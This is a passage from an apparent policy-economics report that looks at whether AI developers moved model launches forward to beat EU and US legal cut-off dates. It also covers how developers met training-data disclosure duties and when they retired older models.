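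Every release planned for the two weeks after the cut-off would then happen just before it, leaving a two-week gap. If the planned dates were spread evenly, these releases would move about seven days earlier on average. This effect would be hard to detect in a small industry, because with 20 major releases a year, fewer than one on average would fall within the two-week window. It would be easier to detect among thousands of small products.

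The value of c depends on how the developer would have used the lost days. It is small if a finished model is only waiting for a marketing event, and may be large if testers are still investigating a worrying result. If the training run is unfinished, an earlier release may be impossible. Long notice of the cut-off date lowers c because the developer can start the whole project earlier instead of cutting tests.

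The model leaves out rivals' reactions. If one company launches early and its competitors follow to protect their sales, a cut-off date could affect releases planned for well after the two-week window. The formula is also an approximation that becomes less reliable for long shifts.

### What makes an early release worth more

E is at most the value to the developer of avoiding or postponing the duties, plus any advantage over competitors that must comply with them. Kaplow points out that exempt firms can be better off than before the law if it keeps new competitors out. The table shows how the window changes with E when c is fixed at $50,000 per day squared. All the cases are invented, and only the third includes interest.

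| Situation | Value of releasing early (E) | Releases brought forward if planned within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent exemption from duties costing $2 million a year, for a system used for 10 years | $20 million | 28 days |
| Two-year exemption from the same duties, for a model withdrawn after 18 months | $3 million | 11 days |
| $5 million of work postponed for two years, at 10% interest | $0.9 million | 6 days |
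| Developer would ignore the duties and face a 10% chance of a $15 million fine | $1.5 million | 8 days |
| Duties bind the firm, and only a $50,000 launch report depends on the date | $50,000 | 1 day |

The exemption is useful to a company only while its product is in use. A developer that will withdraw its model after 18 months gains no more from a permanent exemption than from a two-year one. A company selling hiring software that its customers keep for ten years would gain much more from the permanent one.

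A temporary exemption is worth little if the developer must eventually do the same work. Postponing a $5 million task for two years saves only what the money earns in the meantime, whereas withdrawing the model before the deadline saves the whole $5 million. The EU's two-year exemption for general-purpose models is therefore worth most for models withdrawn before August 2027. Developers had a reason to launch these models early, and they have a reason to withdraw them shortly before that date.

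Weak enforcement lowers E for a developer willing to break the law, because launching early saves it only the expected fine, which in the table is a tenth of $15 million. A developer that would obey the law regardless, or that fears losing customers over a breach, has more to gain from a legal exemption.

When most duties apply to the company as a whole, as in California, only the few that apply to each launch count towards E. If the only such duty is an inexpensive report, the window in the table shrinks to about a day.

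The square root in the formula also limits the effect. A developer needs four times the benefit to move a release twice as far, so even the $20 million exemption brings forward only releases planned within about four weeks of the deadline. Moving a release forward by several months would require a much larger E, or a product whose developer loses very little by releasing early.

### Harm that the developer does not pay for

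The developer's calculation includes only its own losses. Suppose it skips a test that would have found a flaw, and attackers later use that flaw to shut down a hospital. The developer counts the lawsuits, lost sales and repair work it expects, but neither E nor c includes harm to patients that nobody can make it pay for.

A small shift in the release date can do much more harm overall than it does to the developer. The developer's own losses start near zero because it chose the date that best balanced its own costs and benefits. That choice left out harm to outsiders, who may lose from the first day. If each lost day of testing adds $300,000 to the expected harm to other people, a release two days early costs outsiders $600,000 and the developer about $100,000. The developer would still release early to gain any exemption worth more than $100,000.

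Shavell's work suggests strict liability as one remedy. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for all the harm it causes, even if it wasn't careless. It would therefore plan longer testing from the start and count the full harm when deciding whether to release early. By contrast, firms that comply with ordinary safety standards don't pay for the harm that remains. Strict liability works only if courts can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay, which may not be true of a large cyberattack carried out with the help of several AI tools.

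### Waiting, or leaving a market

The same law can lead some firms to wait. Shavell cites economists who conclude that it can be better to wait for more information before making a decision that is hard to reverse, such as cutting down a forest. A developer may likewise prefer to learn what the law requires before finishing a product. If there is an even chance that new technical standards will force a $6 million redesign, the expected cost of launching now is $3 million. Waiting three months for the standards is better if the lost sales come to less than $3 million.

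A clear exemption removes this reason to wait, because a product launched before the cut-off date would not need the redesign. Uncertainty about the duties can then encourage early launches, since an exempt developer is protected however the standards turn out. But uncertainty about the exemption itself can discourage early launches. In the spring of 2026, for example, a developer of a high-risk system could not know whether it needed to launch in the EU by August.

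Firms also wait when a new law offers them a benefit. Kaplow gives the example of a research subsidy available only to projects begun after the law passes. A company that expects such a subsidy has less reason to start early. An AI law that protected compliant new models, but not older ones, from lawsuits could delay launches in the same way.

A company may also withhold a product from one region. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that would need $20 million of tests to get a licence but would earn its maker only $19 million. The company never applies, even if the pesticide is completely safe. Likewise, an AI developer will stay out of the EU if complying there costs more than it expects to earn from European customers. Huber also complained that American regulators often licensed uniquely useful drugs years after other countries had approved them. Kaplow makes the related point that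 some foreign investors avoid countries where they fear the government will seize their assets.

A developer that withholds a model from the EU can still launch it elsewhere as planned, so its testing time need not change. A developer that prefers a single worldwide launch may have an incentive to rush the release everywhere, not just in Europe. Another could rush a small European release to meet the AI Act's cut-off date and keep its original date for everyone else. Theory alone can't settle which response will be most common, because each depends on costs that differ between companies.

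### When safety work takes longer than the time allowed

Limits on delay can conflict with safety even if no legal date is involved. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and also limit how far an AI company falls behind its normal schedule. The "development deadline" in the title is this limit on delay, not the date a law takes effect. It represents the lead that the company can lose before a rival catches up.

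The company divides its computing power among customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from all later models, but nobody knows how productive it will be. In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if the company did no safety research. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times to meet the cap. At Gan's assumed productivity, this would take 17.2 months, or 2.9 months per halving, even if all the computing power went into safety research.

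Development normally takes 18 months in this scenario, and the limit allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the necessary work takes more than 34 months, and no plan can satisfy both limits. The limits are certain to conflict whenever productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed value (17.2 divided by 30). Gan shows that at 0.69 or above, the company can satisfy both by spending a year entirely on safety research and then following its normal development schedule. Its computing power grows during that year, so development needs a smaller share of it and safety research can continue at the same time. Gan leaves open whether another plan could work between 0.57 and 0.69.

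These figures are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. Gan also assumes that the company follows the rules and that its computing power grows at the same rate whatever it does. The basic conflict doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A regulator that fixes both the acceptable risk and the maximum delay is relying on safety research to produce results within that time, and must set both limits before anyone knows how long the research will take.

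## When AI models were released relative to legal dates

Release dates are the most direct evidence on whether developers hurry to beat a legal date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched 13 language models or model families in the eight-week periods before the three main legal dates that have passed, and at least 12 in the eight-week periods after them. Releases therefore did not bunch before the dates, but the totals are too small to rule out a moderate rush.

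### Launches around four dates

The dates in the table come mainly from the companies' own logs for software developers: OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and Google's Gemini update page (2026). Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* and *AI Model Tracker* (2026) give the dates of some older Claude models, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Google's entries for November 2026.

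A launch counts if a general-purpose language model got a new name or version number, or moved from preview to a stable version. Models a company launched together count as one launch. The table leaves out models built only for images, video, speech or coding.

| Legal date | Eight weeks before | Eight weeks from the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025: EU duties begin for new general-purpose models | 3 launches: o3-pro (10 June), Gemini 2.5 Pro stable version (17 June), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stable version (22 July) | 3 launches: Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), gpt-oss (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
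| 1 January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect | 5 launches: GPT-5.1 (13 November), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), Gemini 3 Flash (17 December) | 3 launches: Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
| 2 August 2026: EU fines become possible for general-purpose models, and new systems must mark generated content | 5 launches: Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June), GPT-5.6 (9 July), Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 July), Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | At least 6 launches: Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August), Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
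| 1 January 2027: New York's and Illinois's laws take effect | 5 launches by early December: Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12 November), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Not yet known |

The count after 2 August 2026 is a minimum because it includes Google's launches only up to 3 September. The totals also depend on which models are counted. Adding OpenAI's coding models would raise the count before the date from 13 to 14 and the count after it from 12 to 15. The totals leave out other developers, including xAI, which launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and the French company Mistral, which launched its 3-series models in early December 2025.

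None of the launches around 2 August 2025 fell in the ten days before that cut-off date, and three came within six days after it, which looks almost like the opposite of a rush. The launches before the cut-off were also new versions of models that customers could already use. OpenAI had released o3 in April, and Google had offered previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March. The Commission treats versions from one training run as a single model, so releasing o3-pro or a stable Gemini 2.5 Pro before the cut-off probably brought no extra legal protection.

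Google's video model releases are slightly more consistent with a rush. The company released a preview of Veo 3 Fast on 31 July 2025, two days before the cut-off date. But it didn't rush every model out before then, since it released a preview of a new image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on 26 August.

The launches around 1 January 2026 come closest to the expected pattern, in which launches bunch before a deadline and then lull. Five came before the date and three after, with none in the 50 days between 17 December and 5 February. But the Californian duty that depended on the launch date was only to produce a report, and these companies already published much of its content. A company trying to avoid the duty could also have launched as late as 31 December, yet no launch in the table falls in the last two weeks of that month. The year-end holidays are a simpler explanation for the lull.

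Developers had little reason to rush before 2 August 2026, because the fines that became possible that day also covered models launched during the previous year. Launching earlier only gave them an extra four months, until 2 December, to start marking generated content. Anthropic roughly followed this timetable. Claude Fable 5.1 launched with a text watermark on 1 September, and Anthropic added the watermark to three older models on 3 November. The August cut-off may therefore have influenced when Anthropic marked each model's text, though the launches show no rush.

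### GPT-5 and the August 2025 cut-off

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began and too late for the two-year exemption. This is the clearest case against the claim that cut-off dates cause early releases, because OpenAI knew about the date and released the model only days after it. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) had listed the longer deadline for existing models a year earlier. On 11 July 2025, the company updated that page to say it would sign the EU's code of practice.

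Some outsiders had expected the opposite. VasuGPT's *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* (2025), a newsletter published on 1 August, predicted that OpenAI would launch GPT-5 within a couple of days because of the AI Act, and described Google and OpenAI as "desperate" to release what they could. It cited no source inside either company, and its prediction was wrong.

Under the invented costs in the economic model of early release, launching five days earlier would cost about $0.6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. So either the exemption was worth little to OpenAI, or launching five days earlier would have cost it far more than that.

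The exemption was probably worth little. OpenAI had already promised to follow the code, and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. A company that expects no penalty for late paperwork doesn't need to be exempt from it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a digital-policy group, suggested that developers were "buying time" until enforcement began, citing the sparse descriptions of training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models.

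OpenAI could have hurried GPT-5 even though the model launched too late to qualify for the exemption. The company might have aimed for July and missed, in which case its testers could have worked under deadline pressure. No public evidence shows that this happened. The launch date does show that the exemption was not important enough to OpenAI for it to make sure GPT-5 qualified.

The other launches that week are weaker evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, but if it came from the same training run as Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, it would count as a legacy model whatever its launch date. OpenAI also released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, on 5 August. This is another sign that OpenAI did not try to launch everything before the cut-off date, although these were smaller products than GPT-5.

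### How little the counts can reveal

Suppose developers normally launch six major models a month, independently of one another. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, gives the chance of eleven or more launches in a month:

P(N ≥ 11) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁶ 6ⁿ / n!, summed from n = 0 to 10, ≈ 0.04

A month with nine launches, 50% above the normal six, would not be unusual. The number would have to nearly double to stand out, since chance alone would produce eleven or more launches about 4% of the time.

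The table has even fewer launches. Its three complete rows contain 25 in 48 weeks, or about four per eight-week period. The busiest period had six, but by the same formula it would have needed nine for chance to be an unlikely explanation, with a probability of about 3%.

Combining the three dates helps only a little. If the dates had no effect, each of the 25 launches would be equally likely to fall before or after one. By chance, 17 or more would fall before the dates about 5.4% of the time, and 18 or more about 2% of the time. At least 18 launches would therefore need to fall before the dates to count as evidence of bunching by the usual 5% standard.

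If the laws made launches 50% more frequent before the dates than after, each launch would have a 60% chance of falling before a date, and the expected split would be 15 to 10. The number before the dates would reach the test's threshold of 18 only about 15% of the time, so the test would miss an effect of that size in about 85% of cases. The observed split of 13 to 12 makes a very large rush unlikely but provides almost no evidence about a small one.

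The calculation also assumes that launches are independent, but they clearly aren't. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched models on three consecutive days in September 2026, a month after the nearest legal date. All five launches in the table's last row came between 9 and 18 November, more than six weeks before New York's law takes effect. When launches cluster, busy months happen by chance more often than the Poisson formula predicts, so eleven launches in a month would be weaker evidence than the 4% figure suggests.

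A larger dataset would give a stronger test but bring other problems. The research group Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models going back to 1950, and says major models should appear in it within about two weeks of release. Many entries are academic systems that gain nothing from a legal exemption. Some models are listed as notable because they have more than 1,000 citations, which take time to accumulate, so the database may undercount recent models. It also selects models by their technical importance and use, while the EU exemption depends on when a developer first supplied a model in Europe.

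### Rivals, conferences and training schedules

Competition can produce clusters of launches that look like a response to a law. Anthropic released its new Claude "in anticipation" of GPT-5 earlier the same week, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified*, a news report republished by Value the Markets. If GPT-5 had come out on 31 July, Anthropic might have moved its launch to July too. The table would then have shown two more launches just before the cut-off date, even if only OpenAI's was connected with the law.

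Company events also affect release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro and several smaller models at its DevDay conference on 6 October 2025. If a conference falls shortly before a legal date, its launches look like bunching even when the company chose the conference date for other reasons. The legal dates also fall in midsummer or on New Year's Day, when companies may already launch fewer products.

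Training problems can move a launch by much more than any exemption is likely to. According to *GPT 5*, an encyclopedia article that cites the news site The Information, OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2024 on a model called Orion that it intended to release as GPT-5. The results were disappointing, and the company instead released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Five days on either side of a legal date is a very small difference compared with that setback.

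Comparing places with and without the law would best separate these causes, but these companies usually launch worldwide on the same day, leaving no difference in timing to compare. Another approach is to compare releases with those in the same weeks of years without a legal date. The industry has changed too quickly for 2023 or 2024 to be a good baseline, though the summers after 2026 may be more useful.

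### What developers and their advisers said

No AI developer is known to have said that it moved a launch to beat one of these dates, and no known leaked plan shows a developer doing so. OpenAI's primer explains the dates but doesn't mention the company's release schedule. This lack of disclosure isn't strong evidence that developers left their schedules unchanged, because a company that had brought a launch forward to avoid a safety law would have little reason to announce it.

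Law firms have described the exemptions without publicly advising clients to hurry. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025), published three days after the duties for general-purpose models began, gave the two deadlines for publishing training-data summaries. Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025) told companies to work out when the Act would cover their products and noted the exemption for existing ones. Public newsletters are limited evidence of what lawyers tell clients, because advice about a particular launch is normally confidential.

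The clearest written advice to launch early comes from the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, whose May 2026 guide told companies to "accelerate". The guide came out 66 days before the possible cut-off date it gave for high-risk systems. The consultancy limited the advice to companies whose product was ready, and told them to check whether an earlier launch was technically feasible. It didn't suggest cutting tests, and concluded that the legal uncertainty favoured caution "on planning, not on launching".

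This advice came from a small vendor's blog, which is weak evidence of what large developers did. It also turned out to be unnecessary, because in July legislators moved the cut-off date for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. The guide shows that people may be advised to hurry while the law is temporarily uncertain, even if the final law gives them no reason to.

### Releases that regulation delayed or withheld

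Regulation has more visibly affected where companies release products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, from the EU that year. It blamed uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and argued that the law's requirements for Apple's products to work with other companies' products could weaken privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch.

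In the same month, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data-protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that without this data it could offer only a second-rate product. In July 2024 it also said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It launched a text-only version of the assistant in Europe in March 2025.

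All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties applied, and none involved a cut-off date. The stated reasons also need caution, because Apple and Meta were in dispute with European regulators and could use a delayed product to put pressure on them. But the delays did happen, and they show that a company facing costly or unclear rules may release later in one region, which would reduce the number of launches just before a legal date.

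The largest recent disruption came from the United States. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the government imposed export controls on both models over national security concerns about their cybersecurity safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans.

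Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Sobhan put the interruption at about three weeks, while Bove (2026) put it at two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after the government asked it to stagger the launch, so that model's place in the table may reflect negotiations in Washington more than the EU's August date. These interventions followed no published timetable, so a developer could not have avoided them by launching before a known day.

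### High-risk systems

High-risk systems have no comparable record of launches. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may supply its first customer under a private contract, with no announcement or public release notes. The same is true of many tools for credit scoring and school admissions. A manufacturer may announce a new medical device without saying when it added the AI component.

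The exemption makes counting harder because older systems do not have to register. A public register would show systems launched after the cut-off date but omit many of those launched just before it. Researchers would instead need sales contracts, government purchasing records or a survey of developers, and would still have to distinguish a first genuine sale from a trial.

The current cut-off dates are also still in the future, so any rush before them may not have started. A rush could have happened earlier only in the summer of 2026, when companies did not yet know that the date would move. Published advice from that time suggests that some lawyers were considering how clients could keep the exemption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, written when the August 2026 date still stood, called documenting a system's design the most important step before the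 cut-off and advised companies to control later changes carefully.

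## What developers did about disclosure duties and older models

Compliance with disclosure duties is better evidence of how developers respond to the law than launch dates, which reveal little. Anyone can check whether a company has published a required document. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Summaries should have begun to appear in August 2025 if developers respond mainly to the application date, whereas most should have appeared about a year later if the enforcement date matters more.

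### Counting the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for every summary that developers had published by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. They found four from smaller developers, including the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face. They also counted Microsoft's "data summary" for its Phi-4 model, which resembled the EU template but did not mention the EU duty, as a fifth.

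Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, kept searching. The table adds its later counts, from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and the *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker.

| Date | Summaries found | Models thought to lack a required summary | Found, as a share of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | – |
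| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

These totals overstate the growth in compliance. Developers kept releasing models, so the December list includes summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. The researchers also got better at searching. They complained that the summaries were very hard to find, and said they had come across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident. OpenAI lists its summaries on its *EU AI Act* help page, away from its model documentation. Some summaries may therefore have existed before anyone counted them. But Google and OpenAI are unlikely to have had uncounted summaries in January, because both told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the law required.

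Developers published many more summaries between August and December but did not clear the backlog, and the share in the last column hardly changed. That share is approximate. The 80 documents include ten for older Phi models that the EU duty does not yet cover, and without them the December figure is 60%. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. The researchers found an OpenAI summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and one document may be enough if the two models share a training run. GPT-5 is on neither the list of published summaries nor the list of missing ones.

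The names on the list are better evidence than the totals. In March 2026 the researchers still knew of no summary from a leading developer. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, they had found summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. MiniMax was then the only Chinese developer on the list, and the researchers named DeepSeek and Tencent among the companies without a summary. Both had one by December, as did ByteDance.

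The dates within one company fit the same explanation. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, about 14 weeks later and four days before enforcement began. The document gives only the date of its last update, but it is marked as version 1, which suggests that no earlier version existed.

Microsoft launched a model in the EU after the enforcement date and published its data summary on time. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company released the model on 2 June 2026 but did not place it on the EU market until 12 August, the date on the summary. Microsoft may have delayed the EU launch until the paperwork was ready, or it may have had commercial reasons for the ten-week gap.

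### Why the leading developers waited

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) presumed that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. They pointed out that small research teams had written good summaries, so rich companies could have too.

The Commission published its template on 24 July 2025, only nine days before the duty began. That could explain a delay of weeks or months, but hardly one that lasted into the following summer. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data under a Californian law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both had published disclosures by 22 January, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). These probably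 took less work than the EU form, because California asks only for a "high-level summary" and the two companies answered in broad terms.

A better excuse is that the Commission had promised patience to companies that signed its code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that the Commission at first denied offering a grace period, while internal documents and private meetings confirmed that it was using one as an incentive to sign. Bertuzzi thought the offer might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign, and described it as an implicit bargain whose practical terms remained unclear.

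The European Commission has since described the year differently, as a period in which developers of the most advanced models had to comply but its AI Office could not yet use its powers. The office instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which remain its first choice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, described the supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Developers that published nothing that year may have understood that the Commission would not object.

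The grace period is a weaker explanation for xAI, which signed only the code's safety and security chapter and deliberately left out the transparency chapter. It had not published a summary as of March 2026 either. The absence of fines is the simplest explanation that covers both xAI and the companies that signed the whole code.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing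 to reply.

The AI Accountability Lab found 41 more summaries between 7 August and 2 December. Some may be responses to these letters, but others accompanied new models, and the lab also improved its search. It isn't possible to say how many companies would have published without a letter.

Enforcement also did little to get summaries published for older models. The December list of missing summaries includes six Claude models released between August 2025 and February 2026, although the lab found summaries for most of Anthropic's later models. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was due to be retired on 30 November 2026. As far as the researchers could tell, it spent 14 months on the market without the required summary. Claude Opus 4.1 is a less certain case because it may count as a legacy model.

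### What the summaries contain

To grade the documents, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 checks. One is whether the company gives its name, and another is whether it gives contact details. Each check earns a full point, half a point or nothing, and important ones carry more weight. The researchers average the results into two scores. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. One researcher scored each of the first five documents, and a second checked the scores.

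The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. By August 2026, the large companies had joined, and the typical grades were a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. GPT-5.5 received a C+ and a D+, and most Claude models received a C and a D+.

The lab concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of the duty. For example, the template asks for the most relevant internet domains that the company's crawler visited, but in its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. OpenAI also wrote that it had used text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. A newspaper can't find out from this summary whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on its articles.

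The grading is strict, though. The researchers counted optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that filled them in. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, so a vague answer may satisfy the law and still get a poor grade. The best grades also went mainly to open projects that have few trade secrets to protect. Bria AI, which received a B+ and an A for one of its models, trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail.

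The summaries are thin, but a last-minute rush to meet the enforcement date does not seem to be the reason. GPT-6 Astra came out a month after enforcement began and received the same grades as GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 likewise received the same grades as the older Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have decided how much they were willing to reveal and kept to it. Enforcement got them to publish summaries, but so far it has not led them to reveal more.

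None of this measures safety testing. A company can write a training-data summary without testing the model, and can do so after launch. The EU's safety duties for the most powerful models took effect and became enforceable on the same dates as the summary duty, but developers send their safety reports to the Commission privately, so outsiders can't count the late ones. A company that put off its summary may have put off some safety work too. But companies have commercial reasons to test for dangerous behaviour, since they would lose customers after an accident, and no similar reason to publish a list of websites that copyright holders could use in court.

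The August requests were more relevant to testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and risk reduction. It wanted to know how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. If the Commission published the answers, they would be much better evidence about testing than the number of summaries.

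### Older models often retire before the law reaches them

Developers of legacy models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but many of those models will be retired by then. The retirement dates in the table are when each model leaves its developer's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses it. The dates for Claude models come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, and the October 2026 date comes from *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a blog's guide for software developers. The January 2027 date for gpt-4.1 is less certain.

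| Model | Date of the model | Leaves the API | Time left before 2 August 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 15 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and o4-mini | 2023 to 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 9 months |
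| gpt-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (reported) | 6 months |

For these models, the two-year exemption is in effect permanent. OpenAI released gpt-4.1 in April 2025, less than four months before the cut-off date. If OpenAI shuts the model down in January 2027, it will have sold gpt-4.1 for 21 months without ever having to meet the duties for it.

The companies don't seem to have retired these models to save the cost of documenting them, since most of the retirements came nine months or more before the compliance date. They also give other reasons. Anthropic says in its documentation that it retires models to free up computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI told customers in an email, reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, that it was removing older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection".

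Models released just after the cut-off date offer a rough comparison, because their developers had to comply from the start and gained nothing by withdrawing them early. Claude Sonnet 4, released before the cut-off, lasted 13 months, and Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, released after it, 14 months. OpenAI's gpt-5.1 is due to shut down on 1 April 2027 after about 17 months, compared with 21 months for the earlier gpt-4.1. Two pairs of models are limited evidence, but they show no consistent effect of the exemption on how long models stayed available.

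Developers sometimes retire a model only partially. OpenAI removed gpt-4.1 from its ChatGPT app in February 2026 but left it in the API, where businesses could still use it (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, but still offers it to paying subscribers because many of them like it. If Claude Opus 3 is on sale in the EU in August 2027, Anthropic will have to meet the duties for it, though the model will be more than three years old.

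An old model that nobody can use no longer needs testing. For the leading companies' models, the risk from neglect is therefore concentrated in the period before retirement, which has usually lasted between one and two years, and in the models that are never fully retired.

### Models that a developer cannot take back

Developers of open-weight models publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. They can't retire such a model the way Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4. For instance, a Hugging Face user has posted a copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, including the data summary that came with it. If Microsoft deleted its own page, that copy would remain, as would any on people's own computers.

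The legal deadline has a limited effect on models like these. In August 2027 the developer of an open-weight legacy model must publish its documents or stop supplying the model. Either way, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. From August 2026 the Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but a recall can't remove private copies. A developer that discovers a flaw in an old open-weight model also can't be sure that users will install the repaired version.

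### Microsoft's summaries for its older Phi models

Microsoft may be an exception to the claim that developers neglect legacy models. In late 2025 it published data summaries for its small open-weight Phi models, some of them two years old. The summary for Phi-1.5, a 2023 model, is dated 21 November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Summaries followed for Phi-4 on 24 November, Phi-2 on 4 December and Phi-3 on 10 December. The EU deadline for all of these models was more than a year and a half away, so if Microsoft wrote the summaries to comply with EU rules, it did so very early.

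The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, supports that reading. It describes Phi-4's summary as following the AI Act's template, and the section headings are very similar. But Blankvoort and colleagues said they did not know whether Microsoft intended the document as an EU summary.

California's law AB 2013 is the more likely reason. It required developers to publish documentation by 1 January 2026, three to six weeks after the dates on Microsoft's summaries. It covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022, according to the statute's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) counts 12 categories of required information. The subjects include copyrighted material and personal information, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*, and Microsoft's form has a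 question on each. The form also has two questions that do not appear in OpenAI's EU summary, one about consumer groups and one about data protected by trademark or patent.

Microsoft's later paperwork supports the same conclusion. The 2025 summaries give an address in Redmond, Washington, and no date of entry to the EU market. The August 2026 summary for MAI-Thinking-1 gives an Irish subsidiary, a contact for the authorised representative and the date the model entered the EU market. Microsoft was evidently able to complete the European fields when the EU duty applied. It may have borrowed the structure of the EU template in 2025 to save work later, but nothing in those documents shows that it was trying to meet the duty early.

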